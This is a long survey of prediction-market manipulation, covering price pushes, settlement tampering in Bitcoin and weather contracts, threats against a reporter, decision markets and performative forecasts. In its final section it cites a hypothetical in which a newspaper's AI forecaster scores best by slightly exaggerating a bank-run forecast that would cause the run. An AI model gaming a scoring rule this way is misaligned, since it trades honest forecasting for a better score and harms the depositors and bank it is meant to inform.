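On 15 October 2004, a single trader on TradeSports, an online exchange in Dublin, sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. It recovered within another few minutes. The trader had put in about $20,000, and the episode was covered in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf would therefore not call the attack a failure.

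For a cleaner test, one of the two economists made 11 trades during the 2000 presidential campaign on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange that capped each person's investment at $500. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to back, so the trades contained no information about the election. They totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets. On average, they moved prices by about 4% in the first half-hour. Half of that effect disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. The effect lasted about a day when he traded in two linked markets at once, as someone with inside information might have done.

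### Small pushes in 817 markets

Eleven trades can be enough to show that most of a trade's effect on the price soon disappears. They provide weaker evidence that all of it disappears, because after a few days ordinary news has moved prices by more than any remaining effect. Detecting a small, lasting effect takes hundreds of separate markets.

The economists Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment on Manifold, a website where users trade with a play currency called mana. During the experiment, users could donate their winnings to charity but not cash them out. Between December 2023 and April 2024, for each of 817 markets, they chose at random whether to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points, or leave it alone. Topics included elections, wars, sport and AI.

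The pushes opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the two groups of markets they had moved. The gap would have closed if other traders had completely undone the pushes, but it was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. The last figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. After two months, the average market was still nearly 3 points away from where it would otherwise have been.

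Some markets recovered much better than others:

| Feature of the market | Share of the push undone in a week, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading at or above the median | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not choose which markets had these features, so busy markets may have recovered better for some other reason. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 each, other people undid only 37% of the push in a week.

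These markets were thin. To stretch their budget, Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana ($2 at the time) to move by 5 points. They also excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, but a typical market in the experiment still had only 27. They left out markets due to close within 30 days as well, which might have recovered faster.

One objection is that people correct prices more carefully when they can keep the winnings. When Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved 110 of them by 4 points each, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the two groups narrowed, perhaps faster than before, but remained on each of the six days with complete data.

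### Why other traders leave a false price alone

A trader who sees a price move doesn't know why it moved. Somebody may have read a report that the trader missed, so giving the new price some weight is sensible. Suppose you think an event has a 50% chance and the price jumps to 55%. If you rely only on your own opinion, you expect to make 5 cents on every "No" contract you buy at 45 cents. If you give your opinion and the market's equal weight, you now believe 52.5%, and the expected profit halves. If you trust the market completely, you expect no profit and have no reason to trade against the move.

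Rasooly and Rozzi simulated how traders respond when an outsider moves a prediction market's price. In their basic case, 11 traders hold probability estimates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and none of them learns from the price. After the outsider moves the price from 50% to 55%, these traders undo only about 40% of the change. They dislike risk and have limited money, so each adjusts a little and stops. Adding traders increases the recovery because it brings in more money. When traders simply take the price as their own estimate, there is no recovery.

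This helps to explain why a 44-point crash on TradeSports lasted minutes while a 5-point nudge on Manifold lasted months. Anyone watching could see that nothing had happened to Bush to justify the crash, whereas a 5-point change looks like a reaction to ordinary news. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their pushes worked partly because they were small, and that a real manipulator, who could push again, would do better than they did.

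### Traders with millions

The best-documented large push came in the 2012 US presidential election. For *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) obtained every transaction from the presidential market on Intrade, an Irish exchange where people had bet more than $230 million on the race. One account lost nearly $7 million betting on Mitt Romney to beat Barack Obama. It supplied a third of all the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks of the race.

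Rothschild and Sethi found that on the afternoon of election day, Intrade had bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices between 28% and 30%, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% or 71%. Most of these orders came from one account. Anyone who wanted to push Obama above 71% had to buy all of the offered contracts first. Obama's price was rising on Betfair, a British exchange, but it hardly moved on Intrade for hours. The trader spent over $375,000 between 7:30 and 9 p.m. Eastern time to keep the Intrade price from rising. At 9 p.m., as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, the orders disappeared and Obama's price jumped to Betfair's level.

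For months, traders could see a price difference of 5 to 10 points between the two exchanges. They could have bet on Obama on Intrade and against him on Betfair for a nearly certain profit. But that meant putting up money on both exchanges and dealing in two currencies, and nobody could transfer funds to Intrade at short notice. On election night, moving the price past the wall of orders would have taken more than $100,000 already in an Intrade account.

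The trader may simply have believed Romney would win. But Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair, though an American would have found it harder to bet there. The bets may also have been insurance against losses on shares, but the stock market was not responding to the election in a way that would have made this work. Rothschild and Sethi think it more plausible that the trader was trying to keep up donations, morale and turnout, though they cannot prove it. They doubt that this achieved much, because people were openly comparing Intrade's prices with Betfair's.

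Suspicion fell on another big bettor in 2024. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) mentions a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange, and temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. The bet was probably sincere. The trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had commissioned polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote, and someone who only wants to distort a price has little reason to pay for private research. He also said that he only wanted to make money, but a trader's account of his own motives is weak evidence. Trump won and the bets paid off, which doesn't prove sincerity either, since a manipulator can be lucky. Hanson hopes that traders will do private research, and if the polls were good, the French trader's bets made the forecast more accurate.

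Smart and colleagues built a computer simulation to study how a very rich trader who is wrong affects a prediction market's price. Their simulated traders differ in wealth, expertise and willingness to change their minds, and they bet on an election while receiving imperfect signals about public opinion. The rich trader distorts the price in proportion to both their share of the money in the market and the size of their error. Over a wide range of settings, the market corrects itself quickly, though more slowly when other traders follow the price or are stubborn.

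Errors last much longer when traders are slow to change their minds. In the simulation, a typical trader gives 30% weight to their previous opinion and 70% to the latest signal. If the signals are accurate, less than 3% of the trader's initial error remains after three rounds, compared with 73% for a trader who gives 90% weight to their previous opinion. The simulation probably makes recovery too easy for many real questions, because everyone receives new evidence in every round. Someone betting on whether two countries will be at war in three years may wait months for any new evidence.

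### Depth, outside estimates and time

In a thin market, traders often have too little to gain from correcting a price. On Manifold, an automated dealer takes the other side of each bet, and the price depends on how many "Yes" and "No" contracts it holds. If it starts with 1,000 of each, as in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, moving the price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 mana. Someone who knew that 50% was right could move it back for about 95 mana and expect to gain 5, worth five cents at the exchange rate during the experiment. If the dealer held a million times as many contracts, the expected gain from the same correction would be $50,000, enough to pay for some research.

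Greater depth makes a push more expensive but doesn't guarantee that the price will recover quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a 4-point push might last longer in a very deep market, because traders would need more money to undo it and might take such an expensive bet as a sign of inside knowledge. Nobody has tested this. Intrade's election market was deep by the standards of its day, yet one trader held the price for an evening because the opponents' money was elsewhere.

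An outside estimate gives traders something to compare the price with, which may be why the Manifold markets with a matching question on Metaculus recovered better. Even when it fails to correct the price, it can protect people who use the forecast. Betfair's odds didn't stop the Romney trader, but anyone who looked at both exchanges could tell that Intrade's price was out of line. The outside estimate has to be independent, because a website that copies its probability from the manipulated market would only make the false price more convincing.

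Time matters because a correct bet pays only when the question resolves. A "No" contract that costs 45 cents but is worth 50 offers an expected return of 11%. That is excellent if the question resolves next week, but over two years it is only a little over 5% a year, for a bet that loses everything half the time. None of these experiments varied the time to resolution directly, but on this reasoning, questions that resolve far in the future should be the easiest to distort.

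A manipulator needs to keep the price wrong only until someone acts on it. If a general will use the price tonight to decide whether to move troops, distorting it for an afternoon is enough, even if traders correct it by morning. A nearing settlement date protects a market only if bettors can't alter what the settlement source will report.

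## Can bettors change the event, or the record that settles the bet?

Sometimes they can, and then the usual defence of prediction markets fails. That defence is that a trader who pushes a price away from the evidence should lose money to whoever bet the other way when the contract settles. But if the trader can change the event, or the record of it, the manipulated bet wins. Anyone who notices the plan would do better to join in than to bet against it, which moves the price towards the result the manipulator is about to produce and makes the market seem accurate in hindsight.

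Heavy trading makes a market's price expensive to move, but it does little to prevent someone from changing the result that settles the bet. It also lets them build up a large position first, as LIBOR traders did. The risk depends on how the possible winnings compare with the cost of changing what the settlement source reports.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over the next five minutes. "Up" pays $1 if the closing price is at or above the opening price, and "Down" pays $1 otherwise. A new contract starts every five minutes, day and night. People who hold these contracts can also trade Bitcoin, so they can move the price that decides their bet.

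Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, examined 16,073 of these five-minute windows, up to 8 April. They calculated what each account won or lost from Polymarket's trades, which appear on a public blockchain. They matched the bets to Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Their baseline was 100 days of Binance data from 2025, before Polymarket offered contracts of this kind.

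Polymarket took the settlement price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges and takes medians, so that one exchange reporting a false price would make little difference. But someone who pushes the price on Binance really changes it there. Traders who profit from gaps between exchanges quickly spread the change to other exchanges, and the median moves too.

A manipulator often needs to move the price only slightly, because in half of all windows Bitcoin ended within 6.6 basis points of where it started. Binance traded about $3.15 million of Bitcoin in a typical window, compared with roughly 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket, but a manipulator has to outweigh other traders only for the last few seconds.

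Dai and colleagues found three signs that people were doing this:

- After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each close. In the 2025 baseline, those ten seconds looked like any others.
- The jump was about 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract still traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. Only about 6% of windows were that close, and they are the ones where a small push is most likely to change the winner.
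- About a tenth of the last-moment price change disappeared within the next ten seconds, and about a quarter of it in the near-even windows. If news had caused the change, it should have lasted.

They then picked out the tenth of windows in which late trading on Binance was most lopsided compared with the rest of the window. They label these 1,613 windows "manipulated", though "suspicious" would be safer, because the cut-off is a convention and some large late orders must be innocent. More of them fell at night and at weekends, when it takes less money to move the price.

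In near-even windows, the less favoured side normally won 41% of the time, but it won 65% of the time when a suspicious burst of trading backed it. The difference was larger in windows where the market gave one side at least a 90% chance with ten seconds left. The other side normally won 1% of these, but it won 34% when the burst backed it.

A large late order could tip some of these bets whatever its purpose, so the win rates can't establish intent, but they do show why someone would try to move the price. Suppose a trader holds 20,000 "Up" contracts in a near-even window and buys $2 million of Bitcoin at an average of 2 basis points above the going price. If the trader then sells the Bitcoin at the original price, the loss is $400 before fees. Raising the chance of winning from 41% to 65% adds $4,800 to the contracts' expected payout.

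The main innocent explanation is hedging. A dealer who has sold a lot of "Up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. Dai and colleagues reply that when one outcome is a 90% favourite, the contract barely responds to small changes in Bitcoin's price, so dealers have almost nothing to hedge in the windows where the bursts had their most surprising effect. They also say that a hedger would buy gradually as the contracts sold, whereas the Bitcoin trading was concentrated at the end. This timing argument is weaker in windows where the odds are near even, because the amount of Bitcoin needed to hedge one contract grows steeply as the close approaches, so some of the late trading in those windows may well be hedging.

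### Who won and who paid

Dai and colleagues classed an account as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five suspicious windows and made at least $2,000 in them in total. Of roughly 243,000 accounts, 821 qualified. Together they made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and roughly broke even in the rest. In the suspicious windows, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers, the accounts that continually offer both to buy and to sell, lost $0.6 million. All these figures are before fees.

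The profit estimate is less reliable than the trading data because it selects accounts that made money in certain windows and then adds up the money they made there. With 243,000 accounts, some would pass that test by luck, and those accounts would also tend to break even outside those windows. Nobody observed what any of the 821 account holders intended.

Market makers seem to have noticed the danger. As near-even contracts approached the close, they offered to trade about 64% less on Polymarket than in other windows, while dealers on Binance offered about 19% more. Dealers usually worry about trading with someone who has better information, but a person buying Bitcoin to win a side bet has none.

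In Dai and colleagues' model, the possibility of manipulation also hurts people who buy "Up" without manipulating anything. Bitcoin dealers can see that somebody has bought "Up" but can't tell whether the buyer plans a push. So they infer less from a late purchase of Bitcoin and raise their price less in response, which makes "Up" slightly less likely to win. A manipulator can make up for that by pushing, but an ordinary buyer is left with a worse bet. Bitcoin's closing price also becomes less informative. In Hanson and Oprea's model, other people profit from the manipulator's losses by making prices more accurate, but here the manipulator profits and nobody is paid to correct prices.

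### A longer bet and an averaged price

Polymarket had offered a fifteen-minute version of the contract, settled in the same way, since October 2025. Before the five-minute contract launched, late trading on Binance rose by only about 7% at the closes when the fifteen-minute contract settled, and the price did not reverse afterwards.

A longer window gives Bitcoin more time to move away from its opening price, so a small push decides fewer bets. That probably explains only part of the difference in late trading. If Bitcoin's price moves randomly, tripling the time multiplies the typical move by about 1.7, which would cut close finishes by a little over 40%, and late trading differed by much more than that. The fifteen-minute data also come from the earlier months, when traders may not yet have learned to push the price. Once both contracts were running, reversals were deeper at the closes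 they shared, as one would expect if a single push could win two bets.

Polymarket's change to the settlement price is a better test. The first version of Dai and colleagues' paper appeared on 30 June 2026, Bloomberg reported on it in mid-July, and Polymarket announced new rules on 30 July. From 14 August, the opening and closing prices for the five-minute contract were each a 60-second average instead of a single reading.

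A push in the last ten seconds moves a 60-second average by only a sixth as much as it moves the price, so the trader in the earlier example would have to push the price six times as far. If the price rises in proportion to the amount bought, that means buying $12 million of Bitcoin and overpaying by an average of 12 basis points. The loss grows from $400 to $14,400, three times what the push was worth.

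Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second rule. The table gives the share of windows won by the less favoured side.

| Market's confidence in the favourite | Before: ordinary windows | Before: burst backs the other side | After: ordinary windows | After: burst backs the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40% | 66% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 32% | 59% | 33% | 16% |
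| 70–80% | 19% | 49% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 10% | 49% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 0.7% | 27% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Part of this is arithmetic, since a late burst of trading can't move an average much. (For the same reason, the "after" columns measure confidence 60 seconds before the close instead of ten.) But traders also behaved differently. Late trading no longer rose more in near-even windows than in others, and the price reversals disappeared. Dai and colleagues looked for traders spreading their attempts to move the price over the full minute and found little sign of it.

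They also followed 921 accounts that met their definition of a manipulator before the change. These accounts had made $7.4 million in suspicious windows, and they made $8,000 in the later period. That comparison exaggerates the effect, since accounts chosen for their past winnings would probably have done worse later under any rules. The trading data don't have this problem, and they show an effect in the same direction.

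Similar bets are spreading to other assets. Kalshi began listing fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August 2026. CME Group, a large futures exchange, lists hourly ones that settle on an average over the final 30 seconds or the final minute.

### Thermometers, reporters and voters

The Bitcoin traders changed a real price, and the settlement source reported it correctly. Changing the report can be cheaper than changing the event.

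In April 2026, Polymarket settled bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris using readings from a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes sudden jumps of 4°C and 5°C at the station on the evenings of 6 and 15 April, each of which set the day's high. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one anonymous user won $21,398 on the second date, that temperatures elsewhere in Paris did not rise to the same level, and that meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. France's weather service, Météo-France, told DL News that it had filed a police complaint based on the data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". The airport also relies on these readings to operate safely, so people other than the losing bettors could have been harmed.

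A median of several stations would have defeated this attack, because warming one thermometer doesn't affect the others. The Bitcoin contract used a median, but that didn't protect it, since a price change on one exchange soon spreads to the rest. Combining sources protects much better against a false record than against a real change in the event.

Bettors can also put pressure on a person whose report settles a bet. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh, outside Jerusalem. People who had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day wanted the report to say that the object was a fragment of an interceptor. Fox News puts the amount bet at $14 million. Fabian's own account, *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, describes death threats demanding that he rewrite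 the story. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) quotes one message seen by *The Washington Post*: "You have 90 minutes left to update the lie". Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities, according to NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike*.

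In the terms used here, the threats were attempts at both capture and outcome manipulation. Fabian had no stake in the market and hadn't agreed to settle its bets. An exchange can make a reporter's work worth millions of dollars to strangers by writing a contract that depends on it, without having to pay to protect the reporter.

Somebody also has to decide whether a report meets the contract's wording. Polymarket has settled such disputes by a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token, with one vote per token. Voters may also have money on the result. Suppose holders of 12 million tokens are about to vote "No" and holders of 8 million "Yes". Someone with a large "Yes" position needs a little over 4 million more tokens to win. They can sell the tokens afterwards, so the attack costs them only the trading expenses and any fall in the token's price. As with LIBOR, the total value of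 the bets can grow far larger than that of the market used to settle them.

### When the people betting also decide

Some bettors partly decide the outcome they bet on, so they can change it without tampering with anything. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models the extreme case in which two people, Alice and Bob, decide the whole outcome. Each has some private evidence. Alice trades first, then Bob may trade, and then each votes 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the two votes. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes honestly.

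An automated dealer starts the price at 0.5 and pays each trader for reducing the error in the price. Under one common formula, the payment is proportional to the fall in squared error. Say it is $1,600 times that fall. If Alice moves the price from 0.5 to 0.75 and both then vote 1, she earns

$1,600 × (0.5² − 0.25²) = $300

Bob can move the price from 0.75 to 1, vote 1 and earn $100. He could also earn exactly $100 by moving it back to 0.5 and voting 0, which would make the average vote 0.5. If Alice had moved the price above 0.75, Bob would have preferred to vote against her. So she stops at 0.75, which leaves him just enough profit to make cooperation worthwhile, and they split the dealer's $400.

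The final price and the result are both 1, so by the usual test the market has forecast perfectly. But neither vote had to reflect what the voter believed, and Bob would have followed Alice's lead regardless of his own evidence.

If Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice has to forecast his honest vote, so her price contains information. When Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's evidence favours 1, the collusive outcome occurs instead if the probability that he trades exceeds about 4.6%.

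Chakraborty and Das chose two equally powerful voters to study the worst case, and they set aside large elections, where each person has little effect. Their model also leaves out fines and damage to reputation. It fits a small committee, or a company where a few managers can bet on whether their own product will ship on time. The model suggests that in such groups, even occasional betting by the people who decide the outcome can ruin the forecast.

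### What exchanges and regulators did in 2026

Several of the year's enforcement cases were about what bettors knew rather than any change they made to the event or the record. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) covers one that looks like insider trading, since auditors owe their clients confidentiality.

Political candidates who bet on their own races are harder to classify, because they have both inside knowledge and some control over the result. Kalshi fined and banned a handful of them in April, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). A candidate who buys "Yes" after seeing a favorable private poll is trading on inside information. One who buys "Yes" to look stronger is manipulating the price, and one who buys "No" and stops campaigning is changing the event.

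Kalshi also began to block campaign staff named in federal election filings. By July it said it had stopped dozens of them, though at least one told NPR they had got around the block. Polymarket had investigated dozens of bets on the November midterm elections by late October, and NPR's source said the exchange had referred at least two cases to the CFTC. Polymarket's head of investigations said her team could always find out who was behind an account, even on the international site, where people can trade anonymously with cryptocurrency, but the exchange has an interest in making that claim.

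US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and Dai and colleagues note that CFTC staff restated this rule for event contracts in 2026. But NPR reports that the agency has done little to police these markets and has left most of the work to the companies. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, citing weak integrity (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

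Exchanges can also choose settlement sources that are harder to tamper with. In August, Kalshi agreed to settle some of its weather contracts using data from The Weather Company (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). How much this helps depends on whether a single thermometer can still decide a contract. The Weather Company will also show Kalshi's probabilities in its app and on its website, so it will be promoting bets that depend on its own data.

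Bettors might also be able to change the result of an election, and no choice of settlement source can prevent that. Rajiv Sethi, who studied the Romney bets on Intrade, told NPR that a candidate can be hurt by the belief that their campaign is failing. Someone who pushes down a candidate's price by betting against them might therefore scare off enough donors and volunteers to make the false forecast come true and win the bet.

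## What goes wrong when the forecast chooses the action?

A company's share price can affect its managers' plans, much as a candidate's odds can affect donors. Managers have good reason to watch the price because some investors know things about competitors, customers or the economy that the managers don't. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2011) cites evidence that companies learn from investors' reactions when deciding whether to go through with a takeover. Acting on a forecast in this way gives people new reasons to distort it and can cause trouble even when the forecast is accurate.

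### Selling shares to kill a good investment

Goldstein and Guembel show in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (2008) how a trader with no information can profit when managers use share prices to guide their decisions. The trader sells short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price.

Suppose a company is considering a project that is equally likely to raise the value of each share by $100 or lower it by $80. On average it adds $10, so the managers will go ahead unless they learn something discouraging. One large trader has a 90% chance of knowing how the project would turn out. The managers look for signs of his trading in the share price, but in this case he doesn't know the outcome.

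There are two rounds of trading. In each, as in Kyle's model, a dealer sets the price from the total of all orders. Here there are only two, the trader's and one from somebody with unrelated reasons, who is equally likely to buy one share, sell one or do nothing. The trader short-sells one share in each round. Counting only the project's contribution to the share price, the attack can go three ways:

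1. With probability 2/3, nobody's purchase hides his first sale. The dealer and the managers see that he isn't buying and assume that he probably has bad news. The managers cancel the project, the price falls to zero at once and he makes nothing.
2. With probability 2/9, a purchase hides his first sale, which goes through at $33.33, but nothing hides his second. The managers cancel the project, and he buys back the shares at zero. He keeps the $33.33.
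3. With probability 1/9, purchases hide both sales and the company goes ahead. Its shares are then worth $10 on average, so he makes $23.33 on the first sale and nothing on the second, which went through at $10.

The trader makes $10 on average. The dealer charges $33.33 for a project worth $10 on average because, as far as the dealer knows, the trader's next order will probably reveal whether the project is good, and the managers will then avoid a bad one. The trader knows that he has no information about the project, so his next order will reveal nothing. This knowledge accounts for $7.78 of his profit. The other $2.22 comes from the damage he does, because in two attempts out of nine his second sale destroys a project worth $10 on average while he is betting against the company.

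The managers have good reason to use the price, because this trader has bad news about 82% of the times he sells. Using it raises the average value of the investment opportunity from $10 a share to about $41, even counting the times he misleads them. If they got nothing useful from the price, they would ignore it and the attack would fail.

The same trick doesn't work with purchases. A trader could buy shares in a company with a bad project, push up the price and persuade the managers to go ahead, but he would then own part of a company that had wasted its money. He would also have overpaid for the shares, since the price again includes the value of information he doesn't have.

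A trader who is never informed can't profit from short selling like this either, because he would sometimes sell while the informed trader was buying, and lose money to him. The manipulator has to be someone whose trades usually reflect real information. The attack works best against barely worthwhile projects with very uncertain results, because a little bad news is enough to stop them.

Goldstein and Guembel suggest a moderate charge on short selling. This could deter the uninformed trader without deterring one who has bad news and so expects a larger profit. The company could also promise to cancel only after heavy selling. It would then have to ignore some useful information to discourage manipulation, like the university that commits to giving test scores less weight. All this is theory, though they cite a finding that stock exchanges more often delist companies whose shares attract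 heavy short selling. But short sellers may just be good at spotting companies in trouble.

Prices that nobody is manipulating can also mislead decision-makers. Bond and colleagues distinguish between a price that predicts a company's value and one that reveals what its managers need to know. Suppose investors expect a regulator to rescue any bank that gets into trouble. A troubled bank's share price may then stay high, which correctly forecasts the shares' value after the rescue. But a regulator who waits for the price to fall before stepping in will not learn from it that the bank needs help.

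### When bets on the rejected option don't count

In a *decision market*, traders bet on what would happen under each possible action, which addresses the decision-maker's question more directly. The decision-maker chooses an action based on the prices, and the market cancels all bets on the other actions. Robin Hanson proposed the idea in 1999.

Most designs pay traders using a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which a forecaster with no other interest does best by reporting the probability it believes. Alice and Bob's market uses one such rule, paying for reductions in squared error. But cancelling the bets on rejected actions also gives traders an interest in which action the decision-maker takes.

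Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. Suppose the market pays $10,000 times the reduction in squared error.

If the expert honestly raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B, so the bet on A is void and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B down to 65%, the manager hires A. The false bet on B is now void and costs nothing, while the bet on A has an expected profit of $100. If finishing on time is worth $1 million to the manager, switching from an 80% chance to a 70% chance costs the manager $100,000 on average. The expert has no outside interest in the project or in who gets the job, so the incentive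 to mislead comes entirely from the payment that was supposed to reward accuracy.

In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that when a decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule in a decision market can guarantee that honesty is the most profitable choice for each trade.

Chen and colleagues remedy this by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing each payment by that chance. Suppose the manager hires the favourite with 99% probability and the other developer with 1% probability. If the expert is honest, A has only a 1% chance of getting the job, but the payment on A is 100 times as large, so the expected profit is still $100. If the expert pushes B down to 65%, the expected profit on A is still $100, but there is a 1% chance that the manager hires B anyway, and the false bet then costs 100 times as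 much. The expected cost of that bet is $225, so lying loses money overall.

The manager pays for this in two ways. One is that 1% of the time, the project goes to the worse developer. In this example that costs only $1,000 on average, though a manager choosing among 20 candidates and giving each of them at least a 1% chance would reject the favourite 19% of the time. The other cost is the size of the payments:

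| Chance of hiring A | Expert's gain if A is hired and on time | Expert's loss if A is hired and late | Most the manager could owe on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7,000 | $13,000 | $36,000 |
| 1% | $70,000 | $130,000 | $360,000 |
| 0.1% | $700,000 | $1.3 million | $3.6 million |

The expert's average profit is $100 in every row. At a 1% chance, the expert has to risk $130,000 to earn it. Few people would take that risk, but the theory assumes that traders care only about their average winnings. The manager could reduce all the payments, but then the average profit would shrink to almost nothing.

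The promise to randomise is also hard to believe. Once the market has identified the better developer, no manager wants to hire the other one because of a dice roll, and Chen and colleagues concede that this is "simply not credible behavior". If traders expect the manager to break the promise, they have the same reason to lie as before. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, designed a version with tradable contracts that lets an insurer take on the organiser's financial risk, but insurance can't make anyone willing to choose a worse policy at random. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, still describe making real decisions with such markets as a hard problem.

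### Do people actually exploit void bets?

The expert can lie safely only by trading last. If somebody else can trade afterwards, the trick is much riskier, because anyone who moves B from 65% back to 80% gets B hired and expects to make $225 at the first expert's expense.

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested this with online workers. Each of two urns held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black. The participants knew the numbers and traded in two markets, one for each urn, on the chance of drawing a black ball. A computer then chose an urn, and bets on the other were void. The computer's goal was to draw a black ball, but the participants sometimes stood to earn more if it chose the urn with fewer black balls. Teschner and colleagues did a lot to encourage manipulation. They excluded nearly half the applicants for failing a test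 on the rules, and they displayed the expected payout in each market on the trading screen.

In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone against an automated dealer, and some of them manipulated the prices. The combined error of the two prices was about 33 percentage points when the computer drew from both urns, and about 6 points larger when it always chose the urn with the higher price and lying was profitable. The effect on decisions was small. Across all rounds, the worse urn had the higher price 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% when there was no decision to influence.

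Making the computer's choice partly random did not help. The worse urn had the higher price almost as often (21.5%), and the randomness then led the computer to choose wrongly 40.2% of the time. This is evidence against randomising alone, but weaker evidence against Chen and colleagues' remedy, because Teschner and colleagues describe no scaling of payments to make up for unlikely choices, and their rule was far more random than a 1% chance of choosing the other option.

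In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and the computer chose either the urn with the higher price or one at random. Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation, but their conclusion that a second trader eliminates it is stronger than their data support. They estimate an effect on price errors close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −10 to +9 points, which includes the 6-point effect from the first experiment. Participants earned only about $2.40 each and had no outside reason to prefer either urn.

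Trading last can also matter outside the laboratory. Teschner and colleagues mention the American Civics Exchange, a political market that awarded monthly prizes based on the prices at a fixed closing time. In its first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then switched to a random, unannounced closing time.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

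Decision markets cause trouble because a forecast affects which bets count. A performative forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts, so the true probability may depend on what the forecaster announces. Researchers therefore look for a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability *p*, the chance of a run becomes

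*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, where the expression after the minus sign is zero. A forecast of 10% reassures depositors just enough to make it accurate, and a forecast of 90% is accurate because it frightens them. A forecaster could honestly give either, but the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

A scoring rule based on squared error doesn't reflect that preference. The table shows the average error for several forecasts, where a lower error means a better score.

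| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster scores equally well by forecasting a 10% or a 90% chance of a run, and best by announcing that a run is certain. That last forecast is slightly dishonest and probably destroys the bank. Under squared error, the score depends on both how accurate the reported probability is and how predictable the event is. Normally a forecaster can't control how predictable an event is. Here, the forecaster can make the outcome more predictable by causing a panic, which improves the score by more than the exaggeration worsens it.

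A forecaster can lose by giving a useful warning, like the traders whose bets prompt guards to stop an attack. If a forecast of a 70% chance of a run led the central bank to make an emergency loan that cut the chance to 5%, the forecast's average squared error would be 0.47, higher than for any forecast in the table.

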